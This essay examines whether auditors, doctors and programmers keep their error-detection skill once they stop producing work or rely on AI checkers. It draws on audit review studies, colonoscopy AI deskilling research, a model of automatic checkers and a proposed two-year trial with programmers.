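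In 1994 Robert Ramsay compared seniors and managers as they reviewed working papers that contained both conceptual and mechanical errors. The managers were better at finding the conceptual errors and the seniors were better at finding the mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down. Seniors were more accurate than staff auditors on conceptual errors but less accurate on mechanical ones.

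The people closest to preparing working papers were best at finding the mechanical errors in them, as we would expect if the maintenance claim were true. But managers, who had also moved furthest from carrying out the tests, were better than seniors at noticing when a junior had chosen the wrong test or misread the result. If giving up the work had damaged their judgement in general, they should have been worse at finding both kinds of error.

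Firms don't promote everyone, so the managers may already have been unusually good at finding conceptual errors when they were seniors. If so, the comparison doesn't show that reviewing improved their judgement, but they had still kept enough of it to do better than people who had stopped preparing papers more recently. This is fairly good evidence against the maintenance claim for errors that take judgement to find, which are the errors firms most need experienced reviewers to catch.

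### Lost skill or a different job

Managers probably don't forget how to recognise most mechanical errors. One error that researchers have planted in working papers is a missing sign-off by the person who prepared the page. A manager who misses it probably wasn't looking for it, perhaps because a senior was supposed to have checked already. Managers may also notice such errors but think them too trivial to write down.

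Several studies suggest that rank affects what reviewers attend to. Harding and Trotman say reviewers follow a more conceptual template as they rise from staff auditor to manager. Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), in *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review*, found that seniors and managers differed in how extensively they reviewed and in how they divided their time between forming an opinion and checking documentation. Berg's circus managers may also have judged new acts differently because of their role.

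Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, tested whether managers, seniors and staff auditors differ in how well they find errors because they organise their knowledge of errors differently. They did organise it differently, and these differences were associated with how well they found conceptual errors but not mechanical ones. The managers' advantage on conceptual errors therefore seems to come partly from what they know. Their weakness on mechanical errors needs another explanation, plausibly attention, although Harding's result doesn't rule out the loss of some other skill, such as quickly following references from one page to the next.

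An auditor's willingness to report errors also matters. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors how they would respond to finding an error after the formal review had ended. The auditors were less willing to report it if their office tended to blame people for mistakes, and less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. These auditors weren't acting as reviewers, who have a clear duty to report what they find, but a firm that counts only reported errors could still mistake reluctance for a loss of skill. Reviewers may also be short of time, and according to *Audit Engagement Review*, published audit reports are more likely to contain errors when auditors are under time pressure.

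Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, found that reviewers were less accurate when they specialised in one kind of error, which would be surprising if attention were the whole explanation. Professional guidance once recommended such specialisation, with seniors looking for mechanical errors and managers for conceptual ones. In a later study of 35 managers and 39 seniors, Bamber and Ramsay found that specialised reviews also took longer. The two kinds of error may be easier to find together, since a total that doesn't add up can be the first sign that a junior misunderstood the test.

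An experimenter could test whether managers have lost any skill by telling them that nobody else has checked the papers, paying them for each mechanical error they find, and deducting money for false alarms. If managers then did as well as seniors under the same conditions, that would mean they had kept the skill but had not been using it. If they still did worse, even with plenty of time, the maintenance claim would look more plausible for mechanical errors.

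A firm can benefit from the difference between ranks, whatever its cause. Harding and Trotman found that a staff auditor paired with a senior did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. A firm that removed its least experienced reviewers because the senior ones have better judgement might therefore miss more errors.

### Preparing a paper before reviewing one

Many firms have moved basic tests to *service centres*, offices elsewhere that do routine work for many audits. In some cases these centres do as much as 20% of the core audit work (Carrasco, 2016, *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*). New auditors on the main team may then have to review tests they have never carried out. If AI takes over the same tests, new auditors will be in a similar position.

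Carrasco tested whether this matters with 67 accountancy students, who had an average of about seven weeks' audit experience. Half of them, chosen at random, first carried out tests on a fictional company's investments and wrote up the results. The rest reviewed finished working papers for the same tests, which contained no planted errors. This took about 23 minutes on average. Everyone then reviewed a different company's working papers, which contained five mechanical and three conceptual errors. Some students worked alone, while others shared the room with someone playing an audit manager, who they knew would not review their work.

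| First task | "Manager" in the room | Students | Mechanical errors found (of 5) | Conceptual errors found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | No | 18 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewed papers | Yes | 16 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Prepared papers | No | 19 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prepared papers | Yes | 14 | 1.14 | 0.50 |

The students who had prepared papers found an average of 1.06 of the eight errors, against 0.94 for those who had only reviewed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Preparing papers helped students find mechanical errors, but only when the "manager" was in the room, and it did not help them find conceptual errors.

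Carrasco had predicted that people would try harder with a senior colleague present, and that this would help most on familiar tasks. Students who shared the room did spend about three minutes longer on the final review. Preparing papers may have taught them where mechanical errors occur, but they used this knowledge only when trying hard. That would fit the idea that attention explains much of the difference between ranks. But the striking result comes from only 14 students, and Carrasco counted the planted errors they found but not their false alarms.

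This is weak support for the advantage claim and no support for the acquisition claim, since students who had only reviewed papers found about as many errors in total. But all the groups did badly, and 23 minutes is a poor substitute for a year or two of preparing papers. Carrasco accepts that people can also gain expertise by reviewing, but argues that new auditors who skip the basic tests will probably gain it more slowly. The experiment was too short to show whether they would catch up.

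### Why fraud is so hard to learn

Errors in accounts are often accidental, but in a fraud someone has tried to make false accounts look right. An executive who invents a customer can also forge the order, the invoice and the delivery note. A junior who compares these documents will find that they agree, and a senior who reviews the junior's working paper will find that the test was done correctly.

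Auditors also get very few examples of fraud to learn from. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) notes that auditors report very few frauds, citing a 1989 study by James Loebbecke and colleagues. Suppose an auditor works on ten audits a year for thirty years, and 1% of them involve a serious fraud. That would be three frauds, and the auditor might miss some of them.

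Keeping a company's books would do little to fill this gap, because an honest bookkeeper produces no frauds. Fraudsters have practice at producing fraudulent accounts, but few audit firms would want to employ one as a reviewer. A reviewer who approves hundreds of honest accounts learns little beyond what honest accounts normally look like. Without enough fraud cases and feedback, an experienced auditor may be no better prepared than a newer one for a clever fraud.

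*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors in working papers, and that seniors were no better than staff auditors at judging their own accuracy. The study used ordinary errors planted in the papers, and auditors get even less feedback on fraud than on errors like these.

Training with past frauds could supply some of the missing cases. But if most of the examples in a course are fraudulent, auditors may expect fraud too often and accuse honest clients. The course would also need examples of accounts that looked suspicious but had an innocent explanation, such as a jump in December sales caused by a large customer stocking up for a new shop.

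## What fades when people stop producing, and how reviewers could keep it

Audit managers were still good at finding conceptual errors after they had stopped preparing working papers, but researchers compared them with other auditors rather than following them through their careers. To find out whether a skill fades, a researcher has to test the same people before and after they stop practising it, or compare people who have practised recently with similar people who haven't. Most studies of this kind measure skill at producing work. A few measure detection, but the people in them kept doing their jobs while a machine began detecting faults for them.

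### Fading without practice

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed research on people who had learned a skill and then not used it. According to Gan and Gan, Arthur's team found that skills fade without use, and that skills at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy fade faster than skills at physical ones. Reviewing a program is cognitive and demands accuracy, so the skill seems likely to fade quickly without use. But we can't tell from research on unused skills whether daily reviewing counts as use.

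How much people lose also depends on how well they learned the skill. A 2020 review of safety-critical professions, cited by Gan and Gan, found that retention depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and how complex the task is. A programmer with twenty years' experience should therefore lose less in a year of reviewing than someone who moved into reviewing after six months of programming.

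Like these programmers, airline pilots keep working while a machine does much of what they used to do by hand. Casner found that pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills of flying, which fits what Arthur and colleagues found about cognitive tasks. But hand-flying skills can fade too. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand.

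If reviewing works the same way, reviewers who are out of practice will get worse at it even after a long career. But these studies measured flying, which is production, so they don't show whether programmers who stop writing code will get worse at finding faults.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely cited evidence on detection comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the patient's large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can analyze the video during the procedure and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors' unaided detection changed after four Polish clinics introduced such a tool in late 2021.

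After the clinics introduced the AI, they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
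|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. But the clinics also did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took.

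Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could be regression to the mean.

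Lost skill alone also doesn't easily explain the results with AI on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. At these clinics, doctors with AI still found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had become worse at searching, with or without AI. But a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop in both rates without any loss of skill.

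Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. In the second period they still did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI, about four-fifths as many as before. Three months with that much unaided practice is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, which fits a change in how they search.

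The detection rate also can't separate sensitivity from criterion, because it counts the adenomas doctors found but not the harmless growths they removed. A doctor who started ignoring tiny, doubtful growths would find fewer adenomas but also raise fewer false alarms. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy both before and after AI arrived. That would fit with doctors becoming choosier about small growths, but also with doctors looking less carefully and still finding the large ones because they are easier to see.

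The study therefore provides little evidence about the maintenance claim, because none of these doctors stopped producing anything. It is more relevant to reviewers who usually use an automatic checker but must occasionally work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse unaided after using AI.

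### Replies and later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
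|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's unaided detection changed reliably. The less experienced doctors' unaided detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors had higher rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower rates.

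With 5,013 colonoscopies, the Norwegian study could have detected a large decline. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so both results could be right if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small growths, as their unchanged rate for advanced adenomas suggests.

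Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may instead have been temporary. When researchers measured their unaided detection, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If doctors recover as soon as the AI is gone, without any retraining, they had probably changed their habits rather than lost their skill.

A Japanese study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one hospital where doctors worked both with and without AI over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve even when working without AI, and the others stayed much the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial published with the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the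 research team included people who had developed the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may have improved over three years anyway. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show what AI contributed.

In their letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The study's researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers. The cancers also averaged about two centimetres across, and AI mostly helps with smaller growths, so the researchers think the two groups of patients probably differed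 in some way the study had not measured.

This exchange is about detection with AI, but the same problem affects all these studies. A doctor can raise the adenoma detection rate by finding more tiny growths, even if this prevents no cancers.

### Skill that never formed

Someone who performs badly without AI may have lost a skill or may never have had it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But the randomised experiments Yao describes mostly concern people who were still learning.

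In one study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI scored lower on average in a quiz about the library. They can't have lost that knowledge, because the library was new to them. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had AI write or debug the code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

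An experiment in high-school mathematics is better evidence of how the form of help matters, because researchers chose which AI each student used. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades in practice sessions but 17% lower in exams taken without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave them hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades were not lower. A student may just copy an answer, but still has to solve the problem after getting a hint.

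Another study by David Autor and colleagues included people who already had the skill. They gave practising patent lawyers AI for three months and then set a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not, so using it had evidently not damaged their skill and may have improved it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them got either poor or good scores. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

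Recruiters are closer to reviewers, since they judge applicants. Yao cites a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to the tool and stopped improving. Since they had stopped making their own judgements, the study suggests people need practice at judging to get better at it, but not that they need practice at producing.

Researchers therefore have better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill than that it makes experts lose one. So a software firm's veterans may need only occasional practice, but a junior who has always let AI write the code has no skill to refresh and needs to be taught from the beginning.

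### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan's model shows how a firm could end up with unskilled reviewers even if it understands the danger. The firm employs people to find a certain kind of error and also has an automatic checker that occasionally stops working. It has to decide how much routine work to keep doing by hand for practice, and how much training to pay for. Skill fades by a fixed proportion each period, and practice and training restore it.

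The people and the checker each contribute evidence about whether the work contains an error. If their evidence is independent, their contributions add up when measured as the square of d′:

d′² = 0.25 + reviewers' skill + checker's contribution

Here 0.25 is the level people can reach without special training. The firm accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, so the formula for d′ gives the share of errors it detects.

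Suppose reviewers have a skill of 0.48 and work with a weak checker that contributes 2.25. Together they detect 53% of errors, and training that raises the reviewers' skill by 1 would increase this to 64%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, they already detect 99.3%, and the same training would increase this only to 99.5%. The training costs as much as before but prevents far fewer errors while the checker works, so the firm buys less of it.

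The table shows what Gan and Gan's simulated firms do after a long period in which the checker has worked without interruption.

| Checker's contribution | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill | Errors detected with checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
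| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The firm with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no special training would detect about 13%. The firm then starts retraining its reviewers, and after ten periods they have nearly caught up with reviewers at the other firms.

In the model, this firm bears the full cost of every error it misses, so its choice isn't careless. It does better overall, missing 8.8% of errors in the long run compared with 15.0% for the firm with the weakest checker. It has accepted poor performance during rare failures in return for excellent performance the rest of the time. That would be sensible for some work, but the firm might prefer to set a minimum where a single missed error could be disastrous.

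Keeping a minimum level of skill need not be expensive. Gan and Gan calculate that if the firm with the best checker always kept enough skill to detect half of all errors unaided, its total costs would rise by about 15%. Its costs would still be less than half those of the firm with the weakest checker.

The firm also can't rely on starting to train people once the checker fails. Suppose it needs a skill of 1 to meet its minimum, reviewers keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The firm has to get through the period in which the checker fails and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it must start with

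1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or about 37% more than the minimum. It would need less if reviewers regained skill by checking work unaided during the failure, or if it could postpone some decisions until the checker was back.

Gan and Gan built the assumption that skill fades without practice into their model, so the model can't be evidence that it does. The percentages come from invented settings, and Gan and Gan don't present them as forecasts. The main result can also reverse. If a firm tolerates very few false alarms and its checker is weak, improving the checker may make skilled reviewers more valuable. The model does show that a firm can learn little about how its reviewers would manage alone from its record while the checker is working, and that it can find out only by testing them without the checker.

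### Rules on recent practice

Some regulators already require people to keep in practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft within the past 90 days to fly passengers in it. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary.

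The study of 126 airline pilots gives some reason to think that such rules preserve flying skill. The closest evidence for reviewers comes from doctors who read mammograms. Those who read at least 20 cases a week scored higher on average than those who read fewer. That would support requiring a minimum amount of reviewing without AI, but not requiring reviewers to produce work themselves, since these doctors don't.

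A rule that people must practice also needs records of whether they do. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots were doing so. A software firm that asked reviewers to write some code by hand would have the same problem unless it kept track, and tracking would be especially important if the reviewers were also under pressure to approve more changes.

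### Planted errors with prompt answers

Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers by planting errors in work that someone has already verified. A firm could mix these cases with ordinary ones, tell reviewers soon after each verdict whether they were right, and remove the planted errors before anyone used the work. Reviewers would then find out about errors they had missed, which they rarely do otherwise. The firm would learn how often reviewers catch planted errors and, from verified cases without them, how often reviewers flag errors that aren't there.

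Of the possible remedies, this one has the best evidence from people who judge without producing. Novices learned to recognise broken hips and lung tumours by judging cases and promptly being told the answers. But nobody seems to have tested whether the method also keeps an expert's skill from fading. Training medical journal reviewers helped, but most of the benefit was gone within six months, so reviewers would probably need to be given work with planted errors regularly.

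The method covers only errors that somebody has thought of planting, so for two decades it would have left out the fault in binary search. As with training on past frauds, reviewers could also raise more false alarms if too high a proportion of the cases are faulty.

### Attempting the task before seeing the answer

Reviewers could also form their own view before they look at the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. In a study that Yao describes, experienced radiologists as well as novices made more misdiagnoses when AI gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice.

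A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can notice when the AI's answer differs from it. Another study cited by Yao found that physicians thought more critically when a system contradicted their own assessment, and less deeply when it agreed. Attempting the task first should therefore help most when the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes.

This is good evidence that the order matters for the case being judged, but it doesn't show that attempting tasks first preserves skill over the years. The best support for that comes from chess players who choose a move before seeing the master's, though they are trying to improve their skill rather than maintain it.

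Reviewers can get some of the benefit without writing a whole program. Before opening a change to a search function, for example, a reviewer could spend five minutes listing the inputs the function must handle, such as an empty list, a list with one item and an extremely long list. A reviewer who had included the extremely long list might have caught the fault in binary search.

### Keeping some production

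If people need to keep producing work to stay good at judging it, the most direct remedy is for reviewers to keep doing some of the work themselves. Beginners who spoke an invented language became better at catching its grammatical errors than those who only listened, and students who had steered a cursor were later better at noticing faults when they only watched. But these results don't show how much experienced reviewers would gain from writing code one day a week.

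Producing by hand is also the most expensive remedy, because the firm gives up whatever AI would have produced in that time. Gan and Gan argue that simulations or designed exercises may be able to replace routine production. They cite a meta-analysis in medical education, which found that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. But exercises may not include the odd cases that turn up in ordinary work. A programmer who maintains a real system for a year will encounter faults that no exercise designer would have thought of.

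Until there is better evidence, a firm could reasonably start by planting errors in the code its reviewers check, because this would also show whether they were getting worse. If their d′ stayed the same for a year or two, the firm would have little reason to pay them to write code by hand to stay good at detecting those kinds of faults. If d′ fell even though they were promptly told the right answers, the case for having them write some code would be much stronger.

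### A trial of the maintenance claim

Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams receive an automatic checker in random order and take regular tests without it. This would show whether relying on a checker makes people worse at detecting problems on their own. It would not test whether people need to keep producing work to maintain their skill at judging it, because the researchers would not control how much people produced.

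A trial could test this by recruiting 500 experienced programmers who both write and review code, and following them for two years. Four hundred would continue to review the same amount of code each week, without an AI checker. Half of these, chosen at random, would also spend one day a week writing programs by hand, while the other half spent that day directing AI to write them. The code that all 400 reviewed would contain the same planted errors. Within each half, 100 people chosen at random would learn by the next day which errors they had caught or missed and which sound programs they had wrongly flagged. The rest would not be told.

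The remaining 100 programmers, also chosen at random, would neither write nor review code during the two years, perhaps planning products instead. They would show how quickly the knowledge fades when people don't use it at all.

Everyone would take a test at the start and every six months after that, each with 100 faulty and 100 sound programs they had not seen before. They would flag the programs they thought were faulty, explain what was wrong and propose a repair, so that the researchers could score detection, diagnosis and repair separately. As in the proposed test of audit managers, the researchers should pay for accuracy and tell participants that nobody else will check the programs, so that a habit of skimming isn't mistaken for lost skill.

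On a test of this size, one person's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large for the test to reveal a modest decline. Comparing the average change in two groups of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 0.05, or somewhat more because people's skill will change at different rates. The trial could then detect a difference of 0.2. For a reviewer with a 10% false-alarm rate, a drop of that size would mean catching 74 faults in 100 instead of 80.

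If the programmers who only reviewed and received no answers got worse while those who also wrote code did not, reviewing alone would not be enough under the conditions in which most people now do it. If those who only reviewed but did receive answers kept their skill, the first group's decline would be due to a lack of feedback rather than a lack of practice at writing code. If they got worse too, the maintenance claim would have its first strong support from experienced reviewers.

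If all four reviewing groups kept their skill and only the people who had left code altogether got worse, that would mean knowledge fades without use but reviewing is enough to maintain it. If even the people who had left code did as well after two years as at the start, the researchers would need to keep testing them, since a veteran's knowledge may take five or ten years to fade.
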